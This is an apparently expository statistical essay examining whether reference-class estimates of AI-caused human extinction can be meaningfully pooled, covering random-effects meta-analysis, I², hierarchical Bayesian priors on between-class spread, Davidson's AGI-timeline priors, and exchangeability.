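Statisticians also disagree about the multiplier for prediction intervals. Deeks and colleagues use k − 1 degrees of freedom, as in step 5. A common alternative, k − 2, would widen the range to between 0.0000007% and 99%. In *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation*, Noma and Schwarzer (2026) tested several conventional formulas on simulated data and found that the intervals missed the true value too often, especially with only five studies. The main reason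 is that these formulas treat the estimate of τ as exact. In *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis based on confidence distributions and Edgington's method*, Kronthaler and Held (2025) also found that methods that ignore the uncertainty in that estimate typically miss too often.

Noma and Schwarzer simulate the uncertainty. They draw a plausible value of τ², then a plausible average given that τ², and then a new true value given both. They repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the true values. When within-class error is zero, this procedure is equivalent to step 5, so the range of 0.000003% to 96% already allows for our poor knowledge of τ.

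Random-effects pooling does not account for the bell curve being the wrong shape. Deeks and colleagues note that it is hard to establish whether any particular distribution is right, and five points are far too few to check. The shape strongly affects the extremes. In a normal distribution with a mean of −3.06 and a standard deviation of 1.47, about 2% of classes have an extinction rate above 50%. These rare classes raise the average probability to about 3.3%, which is 38 times the pooled figure of 0.087% and higher than any of the five estimates. Most of that 3.3% therefore comes from a part of the curve where there are no data.

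### I² does not measure the spread

Published meta-analyses usually report a statistic called I², which is the share of the observed variation that is due to real differences and not to within-class error:

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

Equivalently, I² is τ²/(τ² + σ²), where σ² is the typical squared standard error. Because I² is a share, it can change a lot even when the estimates do not. Each row of the table below uses the same five estimates but a different standard error, which applies to every class in that row.

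| Assumed standard error | Q | I² | τ | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.5 | 278 | 99% | 1.46 | 0.000003% to 96% |
| Factor of 3 | 37.9 | 89% | 1.39 | 0.000005% to 94% |
| Factor of 10 | 8.6 | 54% | 1.07 | 0.00003% to 73% |

I² falls from 99% to 54%, even though the highest estimate is 7,600 times the lowest in every row. Larger errors explain more of the scatter, so the estimate of τ also falls, but only by about a quarter. The pooled probability and its confidence interval do not change.

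I² can also stay the same when the spread of the estimates changes greatly. If the five estimates were ten times closer together in log-odds, they would run only from 0.050% to 0.12%. If the standard error also shrank from a factor of 10 to a factor of 1.26, I² would still be 54%, even though the classes would nearly agree.

In *Basics of meta-analysis*, Borenstein, Higgins and colleagues (2017) describe a treatment that improves a score by 50 points on average, with an I² of 50%. The effect in different populations might range from 40 to 60 points or from 10 to 90, and I² doesn't distinguish between these ranges. They recommend reporting the range itself. Arredondo Montero shows with simulated trials that the range can be wider when I² is lower. In one set of ten trials, I² was 70% and the prediction interval for the risk ratio (the risk with treatment divided by the risk without it) was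 0.73 to 1.03. In a second set of ten, I² was 54% and the interval was 0.46 to 1.87.

I² also depends on which formulas the analyst chooses for τ² and the typical standard error. For 13 trials of the BCG vaccine against tuberculosis, the available formulas give values from 47% to 94%. Even a very high I² may not mean much when the data are base rates. Across 134 meta-analyses of prevalence (how common a condition is in a population), the median I² was 96.9%. Prevalence studies can be so large that within-study error almost disappears, and even trivial differences between studies then produce a high I².

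With reference classes, the greater danger is that I² will look reassuringly low. Cochrane's rough guide for clinical trials describes values of 30% to 60% as possibly moderate, which would include the 54% in the bottom row. The standard significance test on Q is just as misleading. If all five classes had the same true rate and their standard errors were a factor of 10, a Q of 8.6 or more would occur about 7% of the time. A researcher using the usual 5% threshold would therefore find no significant evidence that the five rates differ. Deeks and colleagues warn that the test has little power when there are few studies, so a non-significant result does not show that the true rates are equal. They also say that nobody should use it to choose between a common-effect and a random-effects model.

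### Leaving out one class at a time

A leave-one-out check repeats the analysis without each class in turn, to see how much the result depends on any of them.

| Class left out | Pooled probability | Standard deviation of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.087% | 1.47 |
| Known extinction threats | 0.34% | 0.72 |
| Newly capable species | 0.055% | 1.62 |
| Current AI systems | 0.077% | 1.69 |
| Product defects | 0.094% | 1.69 |
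| Previous technologies | 0.036% | 1.38 |

The pooled probability ranges from 0.036% to 0.34%, a more than ninefold difference, depending on which class the analyst omits. Known threats have the largest effect, accounting for about two-thirds of the total squared distance from the mean. Omitting them halves the standard deviation and raises the lower end of the prediction interval about 300-fold, but the interval for the other four classes is still very wide, from 0.0009% to 56%.

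The known threats class should stay in the pool even though it looks like an outlier. Deeks and colleagues advise against excluding studies based on their results, since almost any study has some unusual feature that could justify leaving it out afterwards. Freitas-Groff also considers this class his second most informative, so removing it to narrow the interval would discard evidence he values highly.

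A better reason to change the estimate for known threats is that the per-event rate of 0.0237% may fit the estimand better. Using that rate lowers the between-class standard deviation to 0.81 and gives a pooled probability of 0.20%, with a prediction interval of 0.0007% to 37%. Almost half of the original standard deviation therefore depends on one decision about what one class measures.

In a meta-analysis of similar trials, τ mainly describes how much a treatment's effect varies between patients or settings. Here it is harder to interpret because it also includes differences in definitions, time periods and methods of calculation. Riley and colleagues point out that a prediction interval is most suitable when the studies have a low risk of bias, because otherwise it mixes the effects of bias with real variation. The pooled average is also correct only if the biases happen to cancel out.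 The estimate for known threats is probably too low and the one for previous technologies is probably too high, but nobody knows whether these errors balance.

### How well five classes can measure τ

Confidence intervals for τ are rarer in published analyses than they should be, and with five classes the interval is very wide. If we again ignore within-class error, we can calculate it by dividing the sum of squared distances, 8.62, by the upper and lower 2.5% points of a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom:

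- lower limit: √(8.62/11.14) = 0.88
- upper limit: √(8.62/0.484) = 4.2

The five estimates are compatible with both a τ of 0.88 and a τ of 4.2. With the centre at −3.06, 95% of classes have extinction rates between 0.0016% and 4.4% if τ is 0.88, and between practically 0% and practically 100% if τ is 4.2. If the standard errors are a factor of 10, the lower limit for τ falls to zero, so the data are also compatible with no real differences between the classes.

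This is a general problem with small meta-analyses. *Fixed-effects model* notes that most methods for estimating τ², including Paule–Mandel and DerSimonian–Laird, tend to be unreliable with few studies. One of Arredondo Montero's simulations has five trials, like our five classes. Its average risk ratio is 0.94, almost no effect, but its prediction interval runs from 0.24 to 3.7, so in a new setting the treatment might cut the risk by three-quarters or nearly quadruple it. He considers prediction intervals unstable with fewer than about 10 to 15 studies and would treat them there as a conceptual tool. Deeks and colleagues encourage their use from about five studies upwards, a more lenient standard that the five-class table only just meets.

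With 20 classes and the same standard deviation, the confidence interval for τ would narrow to between 1.1 and 2.1. The classes would have to be separate, so splitting the species class into humans, apes and primates would not count, since all three rates come from the same fossils. Freitas-Groff's collection has only five classes that give a rate for extinction, though he says he probably left others out.

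## Can a hierarchical Bayesian model produce a usable prior?

Like random-effects pooling, a hierarchical Bayesian model assumes that each class has its own true rate and that these rates vary around a common centre. It also places a prior distribution on every unknown, including the centre (μ) and the between-class standard deviation (τ). The model produces a probability distribution for AI's own extinction rate, and the mean of that distribution can serve as a single prior.

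For the five-class table, changing only the prior on τ can move the mean from about 0.5% to 11%. Like the earlier calculations, these figures illustrate the method and are not estimates of the risk.

### The model in four steps

1. Class i contains nᵢ cases, and yᵢ of them ended in extinction. If the true rate is pᵢ, then yᵢ ~ Binomial(nᵢ, pᵢ), as if each case were the toss of a coin that lands on extinction with probability pᵢ.
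2. The true rates vary from class to class along a bell curve in log-odds: logit pᵢ ~ N(μ, τ²). "Logit" is another word for log-odds. Statisticians usually take natural logarithms here, but the figures below stay in powers of ten unless they say otherwise (one power of ten is 2.303 natural units).
3. The analyst chooses prior distributions for μ and τ.
4. AI enters as one more class, with no cases of its own: logit p(AI) ~ N(μ, τ²).

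A computer then generates thousands of combinations of μ, τ and the class rates, favouring those that fit both the data and the priors. For each combination, it draws a rate for AI from the bell curve in step 4. The average of these draws is the probability that AI causes extinction.

Many classical formulas estimate τ and then treat the estimate as exact, whereas this model lets every plausible value of τ contribute to the answer. The model also handles classes with no extinctions. Their observed log-odds are minus infinity, so a classical analysis has to alter the data before it can use them. *Meta-analysis of few studies involving rare events* (Günhan, Röver and Friede, 2018) describes the usual fix for clinical trials, which is to add 0.5 to each of the four cells in a trial's results, adding two fictitious patients in total. The binomial formula needs no such fix, because the chance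 of seeing no extinctions in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. *A beta-binomial model respecting randomization* (Mathes, Schulz and Kuss, 2026) points out the same advantage in a related model that uses a beta distribution for the rates.

Step 1 needs counts, and of the five classes in the table, only previous technologies come close to supplying the right ones (no extinctions in nine categories of invention). To use all five, an analyst has to replace step 1 with a normal approximation, in which each published estimate equals the true log-odds plus an error of assumed size. Röver, Bender and colleagues (2020) call this the normal-normal hierarchical model in *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter*. With this model, the analyst must again guess the standard errors, which the binomial version would have avoided.

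### Shrinkage

A hierarchical model also revises the estimate for each class by moving it towards the common mean, which statisticians call shrinkage. For given values of μ and τ, the revised estimate is

Bμ + (1 − B)yᵢ, where B = σᵢ² / (σᵢ² + τ²)

Here yᵢ is the class's published log-odds and σᵢ is its standard error. The fraction B measures how far the estimate moves. Noisier estimates move further, and every estimate moves further if the classes appear alike.

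If every class has a standard error of a factor of 3, known threats change as follows:

1. The squared standard error is 0.477² = 0.23, and τ is 1.39, so τ² is 1.93.
2. B is 0.23/(0.23 + 1.93), or about 0.105.
3. The published estimate is 2.38 units below the mean, so it moves up by 0.105 × 2.38 = 0.25 units.
4. The extinction probability rises from 3.65 × 10⁻⁶ to about 6.5 × 10⁻⁶.

That is a small change for an estimate more than 200 times lower than the centre. The classes differ so much that each one provides very little information about the others.

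| Reference class | Published estimate | Revised, errors of a factor of 3 | Revised, errors of a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known extinction threats | 0.000365% | 0.00065% | 0.0046% |
| Newly capable species | 0.524% | 0.43% | 0.23% |
| Current AI systems | 0.139% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Product defects | 0.0645% | 0.067% | 0.074% |
| Previous technologies | 2.78% | 1.9% | 0.56% |

Shrinkage is most useful when one class is much noisier than the rest. The nine harmless categories of invention have a standard error of about 0.98 units. With that error and a τ of 1.39, B is about a third, and the estimate for previous technologies falls from 2.78% to about 0.9%.

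AI has no data of its own, so its standard error is infinite, B is 1, and its estimate moves all the way to the common mean. Its predicted rate therefore depends entirely on μ and τ. Röver and colleagues note that when τ is large, data on other classes add very little to a prediction for a new one.

### What a record of zeros can show

The binomial model can use a zero without altering it, but the result still depends on the analyst's prior. The Jeffreys and uniform priors give 5% and 9% for the nine harmless categories, and both start from a 50% chance that the first threatening invention kills everyone.

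Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, objects to using a uniform prior to forecast when someone will develop AGI. That prior, which gives Laplace's rule, starts with a 50% chance of success in the first year of research, which Davidson considers implausibly high. Davidson prefers to base the starting chance on reference classes and to use a number of "virtual successes" to control how fast the estimate falls as failures accumulate. With one virtual success and a starting chance of 1/X, the estimate after n failures is 1/(X + n). The uniform prior is the case where X = 2.

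The table applies several starting assumptions to the nine harmless categories. In the last three rows, every order of magnitude between a chosen minimum and 100% is equally likely beforehand.

| Starting assumption | Estimated rate after 0 in 9 |
|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 9.1% |
| Jeffreys prior | 5.0% |
| Starting chance of 1 in 100, one virtual success | 0.92% |
| Equal orders of magnitude, minimum 1 in 10,000 | 1.6% |
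| Equal orders of magnitude, minimum 1 in 100 million | 0.64% |
| Equal orders of magnitude, minimum 1 in a trillion | 0.40% |

The highest result is 23 times the lowest, although every row uses the same record. Nine harmless cases are fairly strong evidence against a rate of 50%, which would produce such a record only once in 512 tries. They are almost no help in choosing between rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a trillion, since both make nine harmless cases almost certain.

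A hierarchical model has the same difficulty with μ if every class has zero extinctions, as is the case for human extinction. Lowering μ makes a set of zeros more likely, so the data limit μ from above but not from below. If the analyst uses a flat prior on μ, the model has no valid posterior, because the probability spreads over an endless range of ever smaller rates.

Medical researchers face a version of this problem when one treatment arm has no events in any trial. Günhan and colleagues show that no best-fitting treatment effect exists in that case, and they address this with a prior that puts 95% of the probability on odds ratios between 1/250 and 250. This prior carries as much information as two extra patients in the whole dataset. In simulations with two to five trials, it gave less biased estimates and shorter intervals than the alternatives, and the intervals included the true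 value about as often.

They could also check their prior against 37,773 earlier meta-analyses in Cochrane's database, which show how large treatment effects usually are. No such archive exists for extinction rates. The five-class table avoids the problem of all zeros only because its estimates draw on other information, such as mammoth deaths and the shape of a power law, so any lower limit on μ comes from that information.

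### Why disagreement raises the expected risk

The bell curve fitted to the five estimates (μ = −3.06, τ = 1.47) has a median rate of 0.087% but a mean of about 3.3%. If each estimate has a standard error of a factor of 10, noise explains more of the scatter and τ falls to 1.07. The median is still 0.087%, but the mean drops to about 1.2%.

| τ | Median rate | Mean rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.087% | 0.087% |
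| 0.88 | 0.087% | 0.58% |
| 1.07 | 0.087% | 1.2% |
| 1.47 | 0.087% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 0.087% | 7.7% |
| 4.2 | 0.087% | 24% |

The bell curve is symmetrical in log-odds but not in probability. One unit above the median is a rate of 0.86%, and one unit below is 0.0087%. Their average is 0.44%, five times the median, because the high rate is much further from the median than the low rate is. A wider curve increases this effect.

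The 95% confidence interval for τ runs from 0.88 to 4.2, so even with the centre μ held fixed, five classes alone leave the mean anywhere between about 0.6% and 24%. Uncertainty about μ widens that range further.

This produces some odd results. An analyst who trusts the published estimates less, and so assigns them larger errors, gets a smaller τ and a lower expected risk. Adding another reference class with a rate of one in a trillion would lower the median but raise τ, and could raise the mean. As τ grows without limit, the mean approaches 50% however low the median is.

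The arithmetic is correct, and an analyst who believes that extinction rates vary this much should expect a substantial risk from an unfamiliar class. But most of the mean comes from very high rates, which the bell curve includes because known threats are so far below its centre. A symmetrical curve wide enough to cover those threats must reach equally far above the centre. Evidence that asteroids are harmless therefore raises the expected danger from AI, which seems a good reason not to rely on this model's mean.

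### Choosing a prior for τ

With hundreds of classes, the prior on τ would hardly matter. With five, it largely determines the mean.

For years, a common default prior on τ² was the inverse-gamma distribution, which is mathematically convenient. *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* (Gelman, 2006) showed that it can be far from neutral, using eight experiments on coaching for the SAT, an American university admissions test. With a uniform prior on τ, the data determined which values were plausible, but two inverse-gamma priors intended to be uninformative pulled the estimate of τ towards zero. Data can never completely rule out a τ of zero, so when a prior concentrates probability near zero, much of that probability remains there after the data are included.

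Gelman recommended starting with a uniform prior on τ, or using a half-Cauchy prior (the positive half of a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails) when there are few groups. Polson and Scott (2012), in *On the Half-Cauchy Prior for a Global Scale Parameter*, also argue that the half-Cauchy should replace the inverse-gamma as the default. In the simulations in *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021), half-t priors, which include the half-Cauchy, mostly led to less bias, but inverse-gamma priors gave shorter intervals that were about as reliable.

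These recommendations don't specify how wide the prior should be. When Gelman kept only three of the eight coaching experiments, the uniform prior allowed implausibly large values of τ. A half-Cauchy prior with a scale of 25 test points removed most of them. He could choose 25 because he knew how much coaching might plausibly change a score. He expects the uniform prior to work well with about five or more groups, though he worries about overestimating τ with four or five.

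Ordinary medical experience would suggest a much smaller τ than the five classes show. Günhan and colleagues use a half-normal prior (the positive half of a bell curve) with a scale of 0.5 in natural logarithms, or 0.22 in powers of ten. This prior gives a 95% chance that τ is below 0.43 powers of ten, and less than a one-in-a-billion chance that it is at least as large as the observed 1.47. Röver and colleagues offer a comparison for rates rather than treatment effects. If rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, which they treat as an extreme case, the standard deviation would be 1.81 in natural logarithms, or 0.79 in powers of ten, just over half the value for the five classes.

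To see how much the choice matters, we can ignore within-class error and use a flat prior on μ. The squared distances of the five estimates from their mean add up to 8.62, and the probability of each value of τ after seeing the data is then proportional to

prior(τ) × τ⁻⁴ × exp(−8.62 / (2τ²))

For a given τ, AI's log-odds have a mean of −3.06 and a variance of 1.2τ², where the extra 0.2 allows for uncertainty about μ. Averaging over all values of τ gives these results:

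| Prior on τ, in powers of ten | Median τ after the data | Median rate for AI | Mean rate for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 0.22 (for drug trials) | 0.76 | 0.087% | 0.5% |
| Half-normal, scale 1 | 1.4 | 0.087% | 4.4% |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 1 | 1.5 | 0.087% | 6.5% |
| Uniform | 1.9 | 0.087% | 11% |

Under the uniform prior, AI's log-odds exactly follow a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, centred on −3.06, with a scale of √(1.2 × 8.62/3) = 1.86. The 95% interval runs from about one in a billion to 99.9%. Accounting for uncertainty about τ more than triples the 3.3% obtained by treating τ as known.

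Röver and colleagues suggest that overestimating τ is often less harmful than underestimating it, since it widens the intervals and stops researchers from borrowing too much from other studies. That advice makes sense for estimating a drug's average effect, but it can mislead for a rare catastrophe, because a larger τ also raises the expected risk.

An analyst can choose a scale by estimating how much two classes should differ. By Röver and colleagues' formula, the typical gap between two randomly chosen classes is 0.95τ. A τ of 1.47 therefore means a typical gap of a factor of 25, while the drug-trial scale of 0.22 means a factor of only 1.6, which is plainly too small for classes as different as asteroids and car recalls. The analyst should choose the scale before looking at the five estimates, because setting the prior to match them and then fitting the model to them counts the same evidence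 twice.

### Agency, outliers and bias

Several extensions would make the model more realistic, but each needs information that five classes can't provide.

The first is a covariate, a feature of the classes that might explain why their rates differ. Agency is an obvious candidate, and the model can include it by letting the centre of the bell curve depend on it:

logit pᵢ ~ N(α + βxᵢ, τ²)

Here xᵢ is 1 for classes of agents and 0 for the rest, and β is the effect of agency on the log-odds. The prediction for AI would use xᵢ = 1.

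Suppose newly capable species are the only class of agents. Their log-odds are −2.28, and the other four classes average −3.26, so β is about 0.98 and agency appears to multiply the odds of extinction by nearly ten. The standard deviation of the other four is 1.62, which gives β a standard error of 1.62 × √1.25 = 1.81. With three degrees of freedom, the 95% interval runs from odds 60,000 times lower to odds 5 million times higher. That is too wide to tell whether agency makes extinction more likely, let alone by how much. Gelman warns that models with such predictors may need more groups, or informative priors on the effects.

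Another option is a distribution with heavier tails than the bell curve, which gives a single extreme class less influence on the centre. If the five estimates come from a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, the best-fitting centre rises from 0.087% to about 0.16%, because known threats are an outlier and get less weight. Heavier tails also make extreme rates, including rates close to 100%, more likely for a given scale, so they protect the median from outliers better than they protect the mean.

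Explicit bias terms address a more serious weakness. They treat each published estimate as the sum of the true log-odds, a bias and random error:

yᵢ = θᵢ + bᵢ + eᵢ

Freitas-Groff gives the direction he expects for several of the biases but not their size. As an invented example, suppose that the estimate for known threats is ten times too low and the one for previous technologies is ten times too high. Their corrected log-odds are −4.44 and −2.54. The two corrections cancel in the average, so the median stays at 0.087%, but the standard deviation falls from 1.47 to 0.84. Setting τ to 0.84 lowers the mean rate from 3.3% to about 0.5%.

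A bias that has no effect on the median can therefore change the expected risk more than sixfold. The analyst can't estimate the biases from the data, because each class has only one estimate, which is the sum of the true rate and the bias. A prior distribution for each bias would let the analyst express doubt about its size, and others could see and dispute that judgement. This is better than hiding the same judgement in a decision to trust or discard a class.

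### Treating AI as a member of one class

The bell curve treats AI as a new class, which could have a rate far above any in the table. In a mixture model, AI instead belongs to one of the listed classes, but nobody knows which. Weighting each class by the probability that it is the right one gives the linear pool again, which is 0.70% with equal weights and about 0.4% with weights like Freitas-Groff's. This estimate cannot exceed 2.78%, the highest in the table, whereas the hierarchical model's mean often does.

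That limit is reassuring only if the list is complete, which Freitas-Groff doubts. A mixture can allow for missing classes with one more component, "none of these". Suppose it gets a weight of 20% and the others share the remaining 80% equally. If the missing class comes from the bell curve with a mean rate of 3.3%, the total is

0.8 × 0.70% + 0.2 × 3.3% = 1.2%

More than half of the total comes from the component with no data. If the analyst instead uses the mean of 11% from the uniform prior on τ, the total is 2.8%. The mixture reduces the dependence on τ but does not remove it, and it shows how much of the answer comes from unknown classes.

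### Davidson's forecast of AGI

Davidson's 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy is a useful precedent because it weights several reference classes and then updates the weights using evidence. The report covers when AGI might arrive, not whether it would cause a catastrophe. Davidson deliberately leaves out evidence about how close researchers already are to AGI, and uses only the resources devoted to AI research and the fact that nobody had developed AGI by the end of 2020.

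The most important input is the chance of success in the first year of research, and Davidson uses four reference classes to narrow it down:

- Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build suggest a chance between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 50. Davidson considers this the most informative class.
- Other high-impact technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020 suggest less than 1 in 100, since a higher figure would predict too many breakthroughs at once.
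- Technologies that transformed work and society suggest less than 1 in 130.
- Notable mathematical conjectures suggest about 1 in 170. This class has the best data, but Davidson doubts that proving a conjecture is much like developing AGI and considers it the least informative.

Davidson did not find a precise formula useful for combining these, and instead used judgement to choose a range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with a central value of about 1 in 300. This was easier than it would be for extinction, because the highest figure in the list is 60 times the lowest, compared with 7,600 times in the five-class table.

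A formula does enter at the next stage. Davidson places a "hyperprior" over different versions of the model, which means giving each version a starting weight and then applying Bayes' rule. A version that expected AGI by 2020 loses weight because it was wrong. One example begins with equal weights on three starting chances, with 64 years of failure from 1956 onwards:

| Chance in the first year | Chance of no AGI in 64 years | Weight before | Weight after | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
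|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 12% | 33% | 7.4% | 18% |
| 1 in 100 | 61% | 33% | 36% | 8.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 94% | 33% | 56% | 1.5% |

Each new weight is the old one multiplied by the chance of no AGI, then rescaled so that the three add up to 100%. The average chance of AGI by 2036 is 9.5% with the original weights and 5.4% with the updated ones.

Davidson's final estimate also averages over different ways of measuring research effort (years, researchers' time and computing power) and gives 10% of the starting weight to AGI being impossible. The result is about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with plausible inputs giving anything from 1% to 18%. The framework treats AI research as a series of trials, as Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains. Davidson argues that this needn't be literally true, because the inputs affect the answer far more than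 the choice of distribution.

The same updating would work much worse for extinction. Davidson had 64 years of failed attempts to learn from, while superhuman AI has no record in the five-class table. Even a long record of survival would barely change the weights. If the five classes start with 20% each and humanity survives for 50 years after superhuman AI arrives, the weight on previous technologies falls only to 19.6%, because that class already implied a 97% chance of survival. The weights have to come from judgement or some other evidence.

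## When is a pooled number meaningless?

Averages, random-effects models and hierarchical models return a number whatever estimates go into them. If someone replaced the car recalls with shark attacks, the formulas would still produce a pooled probability and an interval around it. Analysts therefore need another way to decide when not to pool.

Objections to pooling often confuse the claim that the average describes nothing real with the claim that nobody should use a single probability for the event. The first claim can be true without the second. For example, if half of a set of machines have a 20% risk of exploding and the other half have a 0.02% risk, no machine has the average risk of about 10%, but 10% is still the right probability for a buyer who can't tell which kind they have.

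In the same way, large differences between reference classes can show that their average is not the rate for any class, without showing that it is wrong to hold a single probability about AI. But the 10% works for the machine because we know that each kind is equally likely, and nobody knows how likely each reference class is to apply to AI.

### Exchangeability

Random-effects and hierarchical models treat several different rates as draws from one distribution. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter, 2009) describes two ways to justify this. The classical justification is that the observed effects are a random sample from an infinite population of effects. But no such population exists, and researchers design each study in response to earlier ones rather than picking it at random. The Bayesian justification requires only that the analyst judge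 the rates to be exchangeable.

Rates are exchangeable for someone who expects them to differ but has no information, before seeing the data, about which will be higher. Let θ₁ to θ₅ be the true log-odds of the five classes. Their joint probability distribution must then stay the same when the analyst shuffles the labels, for example:

p(θ₁, θ₂, θ₃, θ₄, θ₅) = p(θ₃, θ₁, θ₅, θ₂, θ₄)

The same must hold for all 120 possible orders. Under broad conditions, the analyst can then treat the rates as independent draws from one distribution with an unknown centre and spread.

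Exchangeability involves some expectation that the rates are similar, but the stricter requirement is not knowing which is higher. If an analyst knows that one rate is even slightly higher than another, the two are not exchangeable. Rates may have been exchangeable beforehand even if they turn out to differ by a factor of a million.

Higgins and colleagues give an example where the assumption is reasonable. Fourteen studies used the same test to compare how well people with eating disorders and healthy people switch between tasks. A reader who knows only the studies' names has no reason to expect a bigger difference in one than in another.

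A bet is a simple way to check the assumption that the five classes in the table are exchangeable. If they are, then in any pair, each is equally likely to have the higher true rate. So before seeing the estimates, the analyst should have been willing to bet at even odds that known threats, such as asteroids, have a higher extinction rate than newly capable species. Most people would want much better odds, because a species, unlike an asteroid, can compete for resources and spread into new territory.

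The models also add AI as a sixth class and treat it as exchangeable with the other five, which gives it a one in six chance of being the safest and an even chance of being more dangerous than known threats. Freitas-Groff doesn't believe this, because he expects the estimate for known threats to be too low for something that can pursue goals. People who think AI risk is science fiction don't believe it either, because they expect that estimate to be too high for AI.

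The models give the right answer for someone who knows the five estimates only as A to E and AI only as F, because that person could reasonably treat all six as exchangeable. But anyone who knows what the letters stand for has information that the models leave out.

The usual remedy is to assume partial exchangeability, which treats the classes as exchangeable after adjusting for a known difference between them. Agency is the obvious difference here, but five classes are too few to estimate the size of its effect. The analyst has to assume a factor for it, divide the odds for the species class by that factor, average the five log-odds, and multiply the resulting odds by the same factor to get a figure for AI.

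| Assumed effect of agency on the odds of extinction | Pooled probability for AI |
|---|---|
| None | 0.087% |
| 10 times higher | 0.54% |
| 100 times higher | 3.3% |

The data are compatible with all three assumptions, so choosing between 0.087% and 3.3% requires judgement. These figures, like the other calculations from the table, illustrate the method and are not estimates of the risk.

Another remedy is to pool agents separately, but that requires at least two classes of agents with extinction rates. Governments and corporations have only a takeover rate. The best candidate is other human species. Freitas-Groff's very rough figure is that one in 18 died out because of *Homo sapiens*. Even if we ignore that those extinctions took far longer than 50 years, two classes are not enough, because the 95% prediction interval for a third would run from about one in 20 trillion to almost 100%.

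### What the average is an average of

Some statisticians defend averaging studies that plainly differ, without assuming exchangeability. *A re-evaluation of fixed-effect(s) meta-analysis* (Rice, Higgins and Lumley, 2018) gives the example of six studies of a gene variant. In each study, people with more copies of the variant had lower blood pressure, by 0.13 to 0.96 mmHg per copy. The weighted average was 0.45 mmHg, and I² was 50%.

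Many textbooks would say that results this inconsistent rule out a fixed-effects average. Rice and colleagues show that the average is still well defined, because it estimates the effect in the population formed by merging the six groups of participants:

β = Σηᵢφᵢβᵢ / Σηᵢφᵢ

Here βᵢ is the true effect in study i, ηᵢ is that study's share of the merged population, and φᵢ is the amount of information each of its participants provides. A researcher who had everyone's records could estimate the same quantity by running one regression with a separate baseline for each study. Rice and colleagues conclude that the decision to use the average should depend on whether it answers a relevant question, not on heterogeneity.

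The merged population therefore has to be one that somebody cares about. Rice and colleagues illustrate this with trials of magnesium for heart attacks. Several small trials suggested that it helped, but two very large ones, including one with 58,050 patients, found no benefit. An analyst can average all the trials, but the result is useful only if the combined patients resemble the people doctors will treat. Applying it to a new group of patients also requires further assumptions.

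Stevens objects in *The applicability to systematic reviews of common effect, random effects and fixed effects approaches* that what the fixed-effects average estimates depends on the precision of the studies a review happens to find, so researchers can't fully specify the target in advance.

The five-class table has a more basic problem, because its classes don't merge into any population. Its units include species, car models, inventions and years of exposure to asteroids, and no regression could cover them all. The average would have to be over the reference classes themselves. Unlike patients in trials, these exist only because someone decided to group certain cases together, so they have no natural boundaries.

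The pooled probability can change fourfold depending on how we group the reference classes, even when the facts about the world are the same. With equal weights, the geometric mean of odds is 0.087%. If we split the species class into prehistoric losses, current threats to mammals and invasive species, and each part keeps the estimate of 0.524%, the mean rises to 0.145%. If we instead split known threats into natural and human-made ones, and each part keeps 0.000365%, it falls to 0.035%.

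An analyst can prevent this by giving the parts the same total weight as the original class. The weights then represent confidence in each class rather than the number of classes, and the analyst must justify that confidence separately.

The closest thing to a real population of reference classes may be the set of comparisons people have made when arguing about AI, where Freitas-Groff found some of his. We could learn something about the debate from an average over that set, but it would be a poor estimate of the risk.

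### Five tests

In medicine, Cochrane allows its reviewers to combine studies only if the participants, treatments, comparisons and outcomes are similar enough to give a clinically meaningful answer. A common complaint about meta-analysis is that it mixes apples and oranges. Deeks and colleagues agree that the mixture is meaningless if the question is about apples or oranges, but say it may be fine if the question is about fruit. For example, averaging trials of different drugs in a class can show how well the class works. They also remind reviewers that a review needn't contain a meta-analysis, and that quoting an average can mislead when the results vary a lot.

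Higgins and colleagues would use random-effects models with great caution, or not at all, in three situations:

- There is an obvious covariate that the model should include.
- The effects differ substantially in direction.
- Small studies give systematically different results from large ones.

The first applies to the five-class table because of agency. Something like the third may apply too, because there is very little data on previous technologies, the class with the highest estimate. When there are only two to four studies, Higgins and colleagues suggest considering whether the separate results are more informative than a pooled one.

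This advice is for medical studies, but it suggests five reasons not to pool reference classes. The table below applies them to the eating disorder studies and to the five-class table.

| Reason not to pool | Eating disorder studies | Five-class table |
|---|---|---|
| The estimates have no common estimand | All compare the same groups on the same test | They mix animal extinctions, recalls and human deaths |
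| The analyst already knows why some should be higher | No obvious reason | Some classes involve agents, and one has too little data |
| The prediction interval excludes almost nothing | −0.01 to 0.74 standard deviations | 0.000003% to 96% |
| Leaving out one estimate changes the result several-fold | The average of 0.36 moves by about 0.05 at most | The pooled probability can be anywhere from 0.036% to 0.34% |
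| The spread comes from definitions and not from sampling | Sampling error explains 78% of it | One decision about known threats explains almost half the gap between the highest and lowest estimates |

The most serious problem is the lack of a common estimand, because an average of estimates of different quantities is meaningless even when the numbers agree. If 0.1% of cars had a fatal defect and 0.1% of species died out in some period, the average would be 0.1%, but it wouldn't be the probability of anything. More data wouldn't help, so the analyst has to convert the estimates to the same quantity or leave some of them out.

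Differences between rates are easier to deal with when the analyst knows why some are higher than others and has enough data. Megafauna losses, for example, were much heavier on the continents where humans arrived suddenly than in Africa and Eurasia. The rates for both groups of continents measure the same outcome, so the analyst can average within each group and report two results. Someone who expects superhuman AI to arrive suddenly would start from the higher rate.

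An extremely wide prediction interval makes the average uninformative, though not meaningless. There is no exact cutoff, but one way to judge is to write down a range before collecting any data and compare it with the interval afterwards. Almost anyone's range for the risk of extinction from AI would fit inside the five-class interval of 0.000003% to 96%, so pooling the classes would teach them very little. The interval is still worth reporting because it shows that this method can't settle the question.

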